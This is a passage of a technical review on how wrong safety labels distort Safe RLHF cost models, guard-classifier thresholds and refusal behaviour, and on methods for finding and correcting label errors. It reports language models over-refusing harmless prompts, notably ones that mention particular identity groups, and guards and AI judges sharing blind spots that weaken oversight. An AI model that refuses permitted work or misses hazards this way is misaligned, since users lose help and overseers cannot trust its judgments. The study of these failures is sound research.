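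A modest labelling error could matter more for safety constraints than for the checkers used in coding, because an unsafe shortcut often earns more task reward, an advantage that Zhang's wrong programs lacked. Nobody has shown this difference in a controlled comparison.

Developers can estimate the error in the identity directly by sampling steps from the trained agent's runs and having people relabel them. They need to repeat this after further training, since the agent will visit different states. The new raters must also be able to see what the original ones missed, or they will approve the same hazards.

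## How do label errors change what a language model refuses or allows?

A wrong safety label can lead a language model to refuse a harmless request or to help with a harmful one. In Safe RLHF, the label changes the cost model, which changes how much weight training gives to safety, and that weight affects the language model's responses. In a guard classifier, a single label can move the blocking threshold directly.

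### Two kinds of label, one cost

For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the raters employed by Dai and colleagues labelled each answer harmful or harmless and chose the more harmful of the two. The cost model C learns from both kinds of label by minimising, for every pair,

$$-\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_w C_w)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here w is the answer the rater found more harmful and l is the other one. Each s is +1 if the answer was labelled harmful and −1 if harmless, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

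The first term is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of a rater choosing w is σ of the gap between the two costs, so a gap of 2 means that 88% of raters would choose w. The other two terms treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary, whose cost is zero, so that a positive cost means an answer is harmful and a negative cost means it is harmless.

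### One wrong label

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's car. One answer explains how and currently has a cost of 1. The other refuses and has a cost of −1. In each training step, the costs move in proportion to the slope of the loss, which gives the following pushes:

| Labels for this pair | Push on the harmful answer's cost | Push on the refusal's cost |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | +0.39 | −0.39 |
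| Harmful answer labelled harmless | −0.61 | −0.39 |
| Comparison reversed | −0.61 | +0.61 |

Either error changes the push on the harmful answer by exactly 1, whatever the current costs are. The reversed comparison also changes the push on the refusal.

The two errors have different end results, though. If the cost model trained on this pair alone, the reversed comparison would cancel the two correct labels, and both answers would settle at a cost of zero. If the harmful answer were instead wrongly labeled harmless, both costs would fall below zero, the harmful answer's about half as far as the refusal's. The cost model would then treat instructions for breaking into a car as safe.

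A wrong harmful/harmless label also affects more training pairs than a reversed comparison does. Dai and colleagues generated three to six answers per prompt and compared every pair, and an answer's label enters the loss once for each pair it belongs to. With six answers, one wrong label affects five pairs, while one reversed comparison affects only one.

Correct labels on similar answers dilute a single error, so the error rate matters more than any one mistake. If raters label a share p of a given kind of answer harmful, the label terms alone are minimized at a cost of ln(p/(1 − p)). Without errors, these terms push the cost of a harmless answer down without limit. If raters label 15.4% of harmless answers harmful, as one estimate for BeaverTails suggests, the terms stop pushing the cost down at −1.7.

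In their second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues required an average cost of −3 or less. If the cost were learned from the harmful/harmless labels alone, no policy could meet that limit once raters labelled more than 4.7% of harmless answers harmful. Training also used comparisons between answers, which can lower the costs of the safest answers, so the limit may still have been achievable.

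### From the cost to the model's answers

Training maximises reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ. The algorithm alternates between updating the language model and updating the Lagrange multiplier λ, which changes according to

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\text{average cost}-\text{limit})$$

where α is a step size. With α at 0.04, as in the later rounds, and an average cost that stays 0.5 above the limit, λ doubles from 1 to 2 in about 25 updates. The reward's share of the objective falls from a half to a third. If false alarms in the labels put the limit out of reach, λ keeps growing and helpfulness eventually counts for almost nothing.

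Missed hazards in the labels have the opposite effect, which extends beyond the mislabelled topic. Suppose a cost model scores harmful answers 4 and harmless ones −4, and the limit on the average score is −3. At most 12.5% of answers can then be harmful. If the labels missed every hazard on one topic, and harmful answers on that topic make up 5% of all answers, the cost model scores those answers −4 as well. Another 12.5% of answers can then be harmful before the average reaches the limit, so the true share of harmful answers can reach 17.5%.

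The practical results are more encouraging than these examples. Dai and colleagues used three rounds of Safe RLHF to reduce a seven-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers on their test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%. Yet their raters agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time, apparently when ranking answers. If each comparison had a right answer and the raters erred independently, each rater was wrong about 21% of the time. Such frequent errors did not prevent a large improvement. But crowdworkers also judged the final answers, so the test would have missed any hazard they tended to overlook.

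### Does ranking two harmless answers make one look harmful?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons themselves cause false alarms. Raters have to rank two answers even when both are harmless, and each comparison raises the cost of whichever answer is slightly worse. Pandit and colleagues add that comparisons outnumber labels, since five answers have five labels but form ten pairs. In their example, one harmless answer has a fixed cost of −0.9, and raters consistently rank a second harmless answer below it. With two comparisons for every label, the second answer gets a cost of about 0.1 and counts as harmful.

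This example differs from the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' labels in every pair, so an answer has one label term for each comparison. With that ratio, the second answer's cost settles at −0.45. Ranking raises the cost above what the label alone would give, but the answer is still classed as safe.

If the cost model can set each answer's cost separately, a harmless answer's cost can't end up above zero as long as its label is right and raters rank it as worse only than other harmless answers. When its cost is zero, its label pushes the cost down by 0.5 per pair, and a comparison with an answer whose cost is below zero pushes it up by less than 0.5. A wrong comparison can push the cost above zero. For example, if a rater ranks a harmless answer as worse than a harmful one whose cost is fixed at 2, and the cost model sees no other pair, the harmless answer's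 cost settles at 1.

A real cost model uses the same network for all answers, so it cannot set each cost separately, and the problem may still occur in practice. Pandit and colleagues used the Safe RLHF cost model and their own to judge 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted 94 answers, while theirs accepted 786, of which human experts confirmed that 714 were safe. The Safe RLHF cost model therefore rejected at least 620 safe answers. In one case it flagged a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical, presumably because of the alarming words.

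These figures are hard to reconcile with the 85.83% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured for a cost model on held-out labels. The prompts differed, and Pandit and colleagues built a dataset with many harmless uses of sensitive words. They also used a different rule, which counts any information that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. That rule is stricter, so it should have made the Safe RLHF cost model look less overcautious and can't explain the result.

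To fix this, Pandit and colleagues dropped the comparisons and trained the cost model as a plain classifier on 2,500 labelled answers. On 1,172 prompts, human raters judged the resulting language model less harmful than the Safe RLHF model 677 times and more harmful 455 times. However, when Dai and colleagues tried a plain classifier as the cost model, it reduced harm much less than their combined version. Pandit and colleagues also replaced λ with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit, and chose their training data to cover jailbreaks, so their gain may have little to do with dropping comparisons.

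### Do comparisons hide rare, severe harms?

Another criticism is that comparisons make severe harms look too mild. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that a ranking shows which run is worse but not by how much, and a budget depends on amounts. In many tasks the true harm is heavy-tailed, meaning a few runs are far worse than the rest. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to hit more.

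Suppose a policy has a budget of 20 for its average cost, and nine of its runs have a cost of 10 while a tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, so the policy breaks the constraint. A learned cost function with a limit of zero might assign −2 to each of the nine runs and +2 to the tenth. This ranks every run correctly and puts each on the right side of the limit, but the average learned cost is −1.6, so the policy appears to be well within the limit.

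Random errors in comparisons can make this worse, because the Bradley-Terry model infers the gap between two scores from how consistently raters choose the same option. If a tenth of comparisons are reversed at random, raters appear to disagree even about whether a catastrophe is worse than a mild case. Direct comparisons between the two then can't support a gap above ln 9, or about 2.2.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose a dead zone, a margin δ that changes the loss for a run labelled unsafe from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ). An unsafe run then needs a cost C well above δ, not just above zero, for its loss to be small. During training, people label a few of the agent's new runs, and the method adjusts δ so that the share of runs the cost model classifies as unsafe matches the share people label unsafe.

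The table shows average cost and, in brackets, average reward on three simulated navigation tasks. The last column uses the cost model from Safe RLHF, adapted to robots.

| Task and cost limit | True costs known | Comparisons with dead zone | Ordinary comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) |

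With the dead zone, average cost stayed within the limit on these tasks and on three simpler ones, while with ordinary comparisons it exceeded the limit on five of the six. Each average comes from five training runs. Without the new labels, the dead-zone method's average cost rose to 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit.

The dead zone mostly raises costs, a smaller effect than the theory of heavy tails might suggest. If 90% of the labels for some kind of run are "unsafe", the label term alone gives it a cost of 2.2 without a dead zone and 3.1 with a δ of 1. The increase is the same for minor and catastrophic violations, so telling them apart still depends on the comparisons. With the dead zone, a run's cost also turns positive when 41% of its labels are "unsafe", instead of 50%, so some runs that most raters consider safe become forbidden.

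Li and colleagues assume that the labels contain no errors, and name this as a limitation. In their preliminary test on a language model with one billion parameters, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses and preferred the model's answers for harmlessness in 82.1% of comparisons, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF. This fits their argument, but the test doesn't show whether the dead zone helped specifically with rare, severe harms.

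Some later methods do without a separate cost model but still depend on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, extend DPO to constraints and also assume that harm comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. They describe another variant that swaps the two answers in a pair if raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Under that rule, a wrong label reverses the training signal. If a helpful, harmless answer is labelled unsafe and the alternative is a refusal, the model learns to refuse.

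### What a high-confidence guarantee covers

Safe RLHF limits an average harm score measured on a sample of answers, and the true average may be higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method sets some prompts aside and trains the language model on the rest, under a stricter limit than the real one. It then averages the harm scores of the trained model's answers to the reserved prompts and adds a margin for sampling error. If the total is above the real limit, the method returns no model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model whose true average is over the limit is at most a level the user chooses, such as 10%.

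The guarantee covers cost only as the learned cost model measures it. Suppose a language model's answers to 4,000 reserved prompts have an average cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 4, and the limit is zero. Adding the 90% confidence margin of 0.08 gives −0.12, which is below the limit, so the language model passes. If wrong labels led the cost model to underestimate harm by 0.5 on average, the correct average would be +0.3, which is above the limit, but the language model would still pass. Testing more prompts would shrink the margin without reducing the error from the labels.

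HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the harmful/harmless labels. This protects it from errors in those labels but leaves zero without a clear meaning, because comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the differences between answers unchanged, so the cost model would predict the same comparisons, but a language model with an average cost of −3 would now have +2 and fail the test.

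In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, so the result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. Chittepu and colleagues used the learned cost model to decide whether each returned model was safe, so the trials couldn't have revealed an error in the labels. In a comparison that didn't depend on the cost model, GPT-4 found HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

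The guarantee also holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase requests to evade detection.

### A blocking threshold that depends on one example

A guard classifier gives each text a score and blocks those above a threshold. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three guards and compared two ways to set the threshold, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. A balanced threshold trades off missed harmful records against false alarms. Their "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful record, so the guard catches all of them.

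| Guard | Balanced threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Lowest-score threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

(The counts are calculated from the precision and recall that Kezins and colleagues report.) Under the rule, the Llama guard blocked no additional harmless records, because its balanced threshold already caught every harmful one. BERT had to block more than half of the harmless records to meet the rule.

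One wrong label can make a guard block many more harmless prompts. Suppose a guard scores harmless prompts as BERT does, gives every truly harmful record a score of at least 0.48, and must block every record labeled harmful. With a threshold of 0.48, it blocks 6% of harmless prompts. If a rater labels a harmless record with a score of 0.13 as harmful, the threshold drops to 0.13 and the guard blocks 59% of harmless prompts without catching any more of the known hazards. If 2% of harmful labels are wrong, a set of 100 records labeled harmful has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong label, and a larger set has a higher chance. A rule that lets the guard miss a fixed share of the known hazards is less fragile, because no single record determines the threshold.

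Labelling a harmful record safe can instead raise the threshold. Suppose the two lowest-scoring harmful records score 0.30 and 0.45. If a rater labels the first one safe, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.45. If 8% of real harmful prompts score between those values, the guard lets them all through, even though it still catches every record labelled harmful.

This error matters only if it affects the lowest scores. With 100 correctly labelled harmful records, a guard with this threshold misses about 1.0% of new hazards on average. If raters miss a random fifth of the hazards, 80 records remain and the miss rate rises to only 1.2%. But raters are more likely to miss disguised hazards, which probably have low scores.

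Kezins and colleagues later scored 10,000 records labelled harmful. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds from the smaller set. They interpret the lowest-scoring records as harmful texts that the guards failed to recognise, but some may instead have doubtful labels. In one example, the prompt is a list of sexist stereotypes, but the model's reply is a harmless ramble about news articles from Philadelphia. Whether the harmful label is correct depends on whether it applies to the prompt or the reply.

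The same doubt affects Kezins and colleagues' formal proof that all three guards have "safety holes". They represent each harmful record as a point, draw a box around all the points and calculate the lowest score possible anywhere in the box. If that score is below the threshold, the guard fails. A single harmless record mislabeled "harmful" would be inside the box, so a guard that correctly scored it below the threshold would fail.

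Kezins and colleagues also fitted a smooth distribution to the points, and one wrong record in 10,000 would hardly change it. At the balanced threshold, they estimated that the guards would catch 90% of harmful texts for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. This ranking is odd because GPT-2 was the weakest of the three on the 200 test records. The estimates may depend as much on how well the distribution fits the points as on how well the guards work.

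### Refusals learned from the HH dataset

Safety data can cause unnecessary refusals even without errors in individual labels. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's HH dataset and trained models on it. The work is now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2019 to 2023. Chehbouni and colleagues chose old models so that any safety behaviour would come from the dataset and not from earlier safety training.

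In the harmlessness part of the dataset, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot and then compared two of its responses. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the conversations that the crowdworkers had judged less harmful. Only 11.8% contained a proper refusal or a useful explanation of the harm. In 44.5%, the chatbot failed to give a meaningful answer, for example by repeating the question. The other 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. Even if every comparison was correct, a model trained to imitate the preferred responses would learn from many bad ones.

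Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three models on each of three versions of the data: the full dataset, the helpfulness part alone, and a "filtered" version that left out every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes unsafe requests and harmless questions with alarming words.

| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
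|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

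The models learned from the harmlessness data to refuse, and to refuse unsafe prompts more often than safe ones. Some of these refusals were failures to answer, because the test counted any response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and the models had also learned to apologise for not understanding the question.

The models refused safe prompts about some groups more often than about others. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Terms such as "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness data, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data, where crowdworkers tried to provoke the chatbot.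 The models had probably learned to associate some groups with harm. Correcting wrong labels wouldn't remove that association if the data contained too few harmless questions about those groups.

Filtering reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every identity term. Across all of XSTest, however, GPT-2's refusals fell by 10.6 percentage points for safe prompts and 12.1 for unsafe ones, so the model refused less often overall but did not get better at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones.

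Filtering also removed whole conversations and corrected no labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the over-refusal came from wrong labels. A direct test would train one model on the original labels and another on corrected labels for the same prompts and answers, then compare what each refuses. The students' relabelling of WildGuardMix allowed such a comparison for a classifier, which improved only slightly. In a language model trained with a cost limit, λ could amplify even a small change in the cost model.

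## Can wrong labels be found and corrected?

Developers can collect more labels, search for ones that look wrong, adjust the training loss or have a language model relabel the data. Each method relies on an assumption about how the errors arose, and in safety data that assumption is most likely to fail for disguised or rare hazards.

### Asking more raters

The simplest remedy is to have several raters label each item and take the majority verdict. Suppose three raters each mislabel 10% of items and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

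$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

Three raters would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five would cut it to 0.9%. The third rater only has to look at the 18% of items on which the first two disagree.

If a tenth of the items are hazards so well disguised that every rater misses them, and raters make no other errors, then each rater is wrong 10% of the time and so is the majority, however many raters vote. Real data probably lie between this case and fully independent errors. If half of each rater's errors fall on items that every rater gets wrong and the other half are independent, a majority vote of three raters has an error rate of 5.8%, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 5%.

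A standard formula expresses this overlap as an equivalent number of independent raters. With n raters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged 1,000 sentence pairs, mostly on whether one sentence followed from the other, and the majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

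Weighting the panel's votes by accuracy, or combining them with Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each rater's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Human annotators' errors overlapped less than the models', but this comparison favours the humans because other humans set the correct answers.

### Confident learning

Many datasets have only one label per item, and collecting more may cost too much. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find suspicious labels in such data. Northcutt later used this method to audit ten popular test sets.

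The method splits the data into, say, four parts. A model trained on three of them predicts the labels in the fourth, and this repeats until every item has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. The method then sets a threshold for each class, which is the average predicted probability of that class among the items labelled with it. An item counts as likely unsafe if its predicted probability of being unsafe reaches the "unsafe" threshold, whatever its recorded label. If an item reaches both thresholds, it counts as the more probable class, and if it reaches neither, it isn't counted.

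Suppose there are ten clips of swerving cars. Raters labelled six of them safe, and the model gives these a 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 40% and 90% chance of being unsafe. They labelled the other four unsafe, and the model gives these 95%, 85%, 70% and 10%. The average predicted chance of "safe" among the first six is 73%, and the average chance of "unsafe" among the other four is 65%. The clip at 40% reaches neither threshold. The other nine give this table:

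| | Likely safe | Likely unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as safe | 4 | 1 |
| Recorded as unsafe | 1 | 3 |

The next step scales each row to the number of labels it should contain, so the first row becomes 4.8 and 1.2. The method therefore estimates that 2.2 of the ten labels are wrong, with an a of 17% and an m of 29%. To find the labels most likely to be wrong, it ranks the clips by the probability the model gives to their recorded labels. Two clips tie for the lowest, at 10%. The method removes both and trains a new model on the rest.

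Northcutt and colleagues prove that this method finds exactly the wrong labels if the noise is class-conditional and the model's probabilities fall on the correct side of the thresholds. The second condition is hard to meet for rare hazards. In the example, suppose the clip labelled safe shows a driver squeezing past a cyclist whom the rater overlooked. The suspicious clip labelled unsafe shows a swerve in thick fog, and its label is right. No other clip contains fog, so the model that scored this one was trained without any and predicted it was safe because it resembles safe swerves. The method ranks both clips equally. Removing them deletes a real error, but also the only evidence that fog is dangerous.

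The survey *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) explains that where examples are few and their labels differ, the data alone cannot distinguish a wrong label from a valid exception, so a better algorithm may not help. Improving the overall accuracy of the labels may even require deleting the exceptions. Suppose 1,000 similar clips include one hazard, and raters correctly reject it but also reject ten safe clips by mistake. Relabelling all eleven as safe reduces the number of wrong labels from ten to one and raises accuracy from 99.0% to 99.9%, but the only hazard is now labelled safe.

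An experiment on Russian text shows a similar tendency. In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) applied confident learning to 8,524 sentences labelled as linguistically acceptable or unacceptable. The method flagged 1,567 sentences, of which 1,289 came from the rarer class, "unacceptable". Removing the flagged sentences lowered a classifier's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, from 0.664 to 0.626. Removing the same number at random lowered it further, to 0.610, so the method's selection was better than random, but the classifier still performed best with all the data.

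The same treatment raised the score from 0.644 to 0.658 on a smaller dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Shevchenko and Bruches take this as a sign that the dataset was noisy, since the method had flagged 35% of its labels. However, nobody checked the flagged labels, and a classifier that scores this low will contradict many correct ones. The gain could also be chance, since the test set had a few hundred examples.

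Using the ranking as a queue for human review is safer. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) ranked items by how improbable their labels were according to a fine-tuned language model. Checking the top-ranked items, as many as there were thought to be errors in the dataset, uncovered up to 69% of the errors. Adding confident learning to the ranking made little difference.

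Errors that whole groups of people make were harder to find. In a set of tweets with a grammatical label for each word, this check found 66% of the errors that came from individual workers, but only 48% of those where most of the crowd had contradicted the experts, even though the crowd's errors were four times as common. Models also learned these systematic errors. As the errors increased, accuracy seemed to rise when Chong and colleagues measured it against labels with the same faults, but true accuracy fell.

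A developer can also make "unsafe" labels harder to remove than to add, by requiring a person to confirm that a label is wrong before deleting it. The Protect guard's developers used a stricter rule for images and kept every original "unsafe" label. This preserves correct labels of rare hazards, but it also leaves false alarms in the data.

### Correcting the loss

Another approach leaves the labels alone and changes how training uses them. Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with one that is right on average despite the noise. Let ℓ(unsafe) be the loss that a prediction would incur if the state were unsafe, and ℓ(safe) the loss if it were safe. The corrected losses for the two recorded labels are

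$$\tilde\ell(\text{unsafe})=\frac{(1-a)\,\ell(\text{unsafe})-m\,\ell(\text{safe})}{1-a-m}$$

$$\tilde\ell(\text{safe})=\frac{(1-m)\,\ell(\text{safe})-a\,\ell(\text{unsafe})}{1-a-m}$$

Suppose raters label 10% of safe clips "unsafe" (a) and 20% of unsafe clips "safe" (m). A model predicts that a clip is fairly safe, so its loss is 2 if the clip is unsafe and 0.2 if it is safe. The corrected loss is then 1.76/0.7, or 2.51, when the label is "unsafe", and −0.04/0.7, or −0.06, when it is "safe". If the clip is truly unsafe, raters label it "unsafe" 80% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.8 × 2.51 − 0.2 × 0.06 = 2.0. If it is truly safe, the average is 0.1 × 2.51 − 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.2. Both averages match the loss that correct labels would give.

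The correction works only if a and m are known. Natarajan and colleagues assume this in their proofs but say that in practice one can try several values and keep those that work best on held-out data. The held-out labels need to be more reliable than the training labels. If they contain the same errors, the model that best reproduces those errors will score highest, and that is usually the one trained without any correction.

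The rates must also be the same throughout each class. Suppose m is 20% on average but 60% for cyclists at dusk. For an unsafe clip of a cyclist at dusk, the average corrected loss is 0.4 × 2.51 − 0.6 × 0.06, or 0.97, about half of what it should be. Given enough data, a model trained this way would estimate the clip's risk at 43%, when the true risk is 100%. A classifier with a 50% threshold would allow the clip, but a constraint that forbids any risk above 1% would still block it.

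A separate pair of rates for each kind of clip would fix this, but noisy labels alone are not enough to estimate them. Suppose 20% of the labels for some kind of clip are "unsafe". The labels may be right, and 20% of the clips are unsafe. All the clips may be safe, and raters wrongly label 20% of them unsafe. Or 40% may be unsafe, and raters miss half of those. All three explanations predict the same labels, so more labels of the same sort would not help to choose between them.

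Under class-conditional noise, a and m are the same for every clip, so the labels on other clips help limit their values. If some other kind of clip is labeled "unsafe" only 2% of the time, then a cannot exceed 2% for any clip, which rules out the second explanation. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) uses the class-conditional assumption to estimate the rates from one noisy label per item, under the usual condition that a and m sum to less than one. When the rates can differ from clip to clip, evidence about one kind of clip no longer limits the rates for another.

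Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, get round this by assuming that similar items have similar noise rates. Their method outperformed earlier ones on four artificial and two real datasets. The assumption is plausible, but it doesn't help when raters overlook cyclists in every dusk scene, because similar clips are then mislabelled in the same way.

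*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that with C classes, 2C − 1 labels per item are enough to determine the noise rates and fewer are not, so two classes, safe and unsafe, require three labels per item. The labels must be independent given the true class, so the result doesn't cover raters who tend to mislabel the same items. One also needs to know how often each combination of three labels occurs, which has to be estimated from many items. To avoid paying for extra labels, Nguyen and colleagues generate them from the labels of similar items, much as the nearest-neighbour estimator in Zhu's audit does, so their method relies on the same assumption about neighbours.

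### Relabelling by language models

Language models can relabel a large dataset at a small fraction of the cost of human raters. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested how well these models find labeling errors in four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. They averaged the predictions of four models, each given four differently worded prompts. Two of the researchers then judged every case where the models' prediction differed from the original label, without seeing either one.

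When the models disagreed with the original label, the label was wrong in 28% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident, it was wrong in over two thirds of cases. Automatically reversing the labels that the models rejected with high confidence improved a classifier trained on the data, while reversing the same number at random did not. These models are now old, and current ones may do better. Nahum and colleagues did not check labels that the models agreed with, so they would have missed any errors that the models shared with the original labels.

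Whether a text contradicts its source is mostly a question of fact, but a model may disagree with a safety label because it applies a different standard. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the language model Haiku judged 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. It flagged 65% of the comments labeled toxic and 19% of the rest, so its agreement with the dataset was low (kappa 0.25). Replacing the original labels with Haiku's would change about a fifth of them, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. Some of these changes would be corrections, since human annotators also rejected nearly a fifth of the labels that Zhu's algorithm had left alone. But a developer who accepted all the changes would adopt a stricter standard without having decided to.

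Some models also miss harm when the wording is mild. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that two older guard classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. In one of its examples, a small model failed to flag a statement with no slurs or profanity that said public schools should exclude disabled children. Another small model flagged it, so a second model can be a useful auditor when its weaknesses differ from the first one's.

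The strongest models seem to differ less in their weaknesses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several groups of models choose between paired answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the Safe RLHF project. The table compares the models' choices on 300 pairs with the choices recorded in the dataset.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority | Equivalent independent judges |
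|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 65% | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 65.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
| These six company models and five open ones | 67% | 71.3% | 3.1 |

A vote among the three strongest models was slightly less accurate than those models were on average, although they came from three different companies. Adding the small models to the larger ones helped a little, but with 300 pairs these differences could be due to chance.

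Part of the overlap in the judges' errors may come from the dataset. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the reference labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they report this for their ten weaker judges, whose own errors would hide the effect. On RewardBench, another set of paired answers, the three strong models matched the reference about 92% of the time, and their errors still had a correlation of 0.56. This makes it more likely that the models really do share mistakes, though a few wrong reference labels could also produce part of that correlation.

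Other studies also found that models make similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model acting as judge overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge with a different design. That paper lists disagreement among the human raters as a possible cause.

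These overlaps matter most when the same kind of model labels the data, audits the labels and tests the result. Suppose a labelling model misses 20 of 100 hazards. An auditor that independently misses a fifth of all hazards would overlook about four of those 20, but one that misses the same hazards as the labelling model would overlook all 20. A guard trained on those labels would probably let the same 20 hazards through, and if that second auditor also graded the guard, it would find no missed hazards.

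A language model can correct labels during training. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and replaced a recorded answer with the model's own most common answer if that answer stayed the same and became more frequent. When half of the recorded answers were replaced by text the model would never produce, its average score rose from 36.1 to 44.9. Their proof assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. A model that consistently fails to recognise a hazard doesn't meet that condition, and this method would add its mistake to the labels.

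### Spending a small budget of trusted labels

Detecting a shared blind spot requires labels from another source, such as an expert with time to investigate or a record of what happened. These labels are expensive, so a developer might be able to afford only a thousand.

Checking a random sample is the most straightforward way to estimate the noise rates, but most of the cases in it will be harmless. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), three of the researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. Only 2.7% of the randomly chosen posts were unsafe, so a sample of a thousand would contain about 27 hazards. If the original labels miss a fifth of hazards, that sample would reveal only five or six of the errors. To guarantee that a constraint misses at most 5% of hazards, at least 59 confirmed hazards are needed, which would take about 2,200 random posts.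 Of the posts that Bluesky's own moderation had flagged, 83.7% were unsafe, but checking them wouldn't reveal which hazards the moderation misses.

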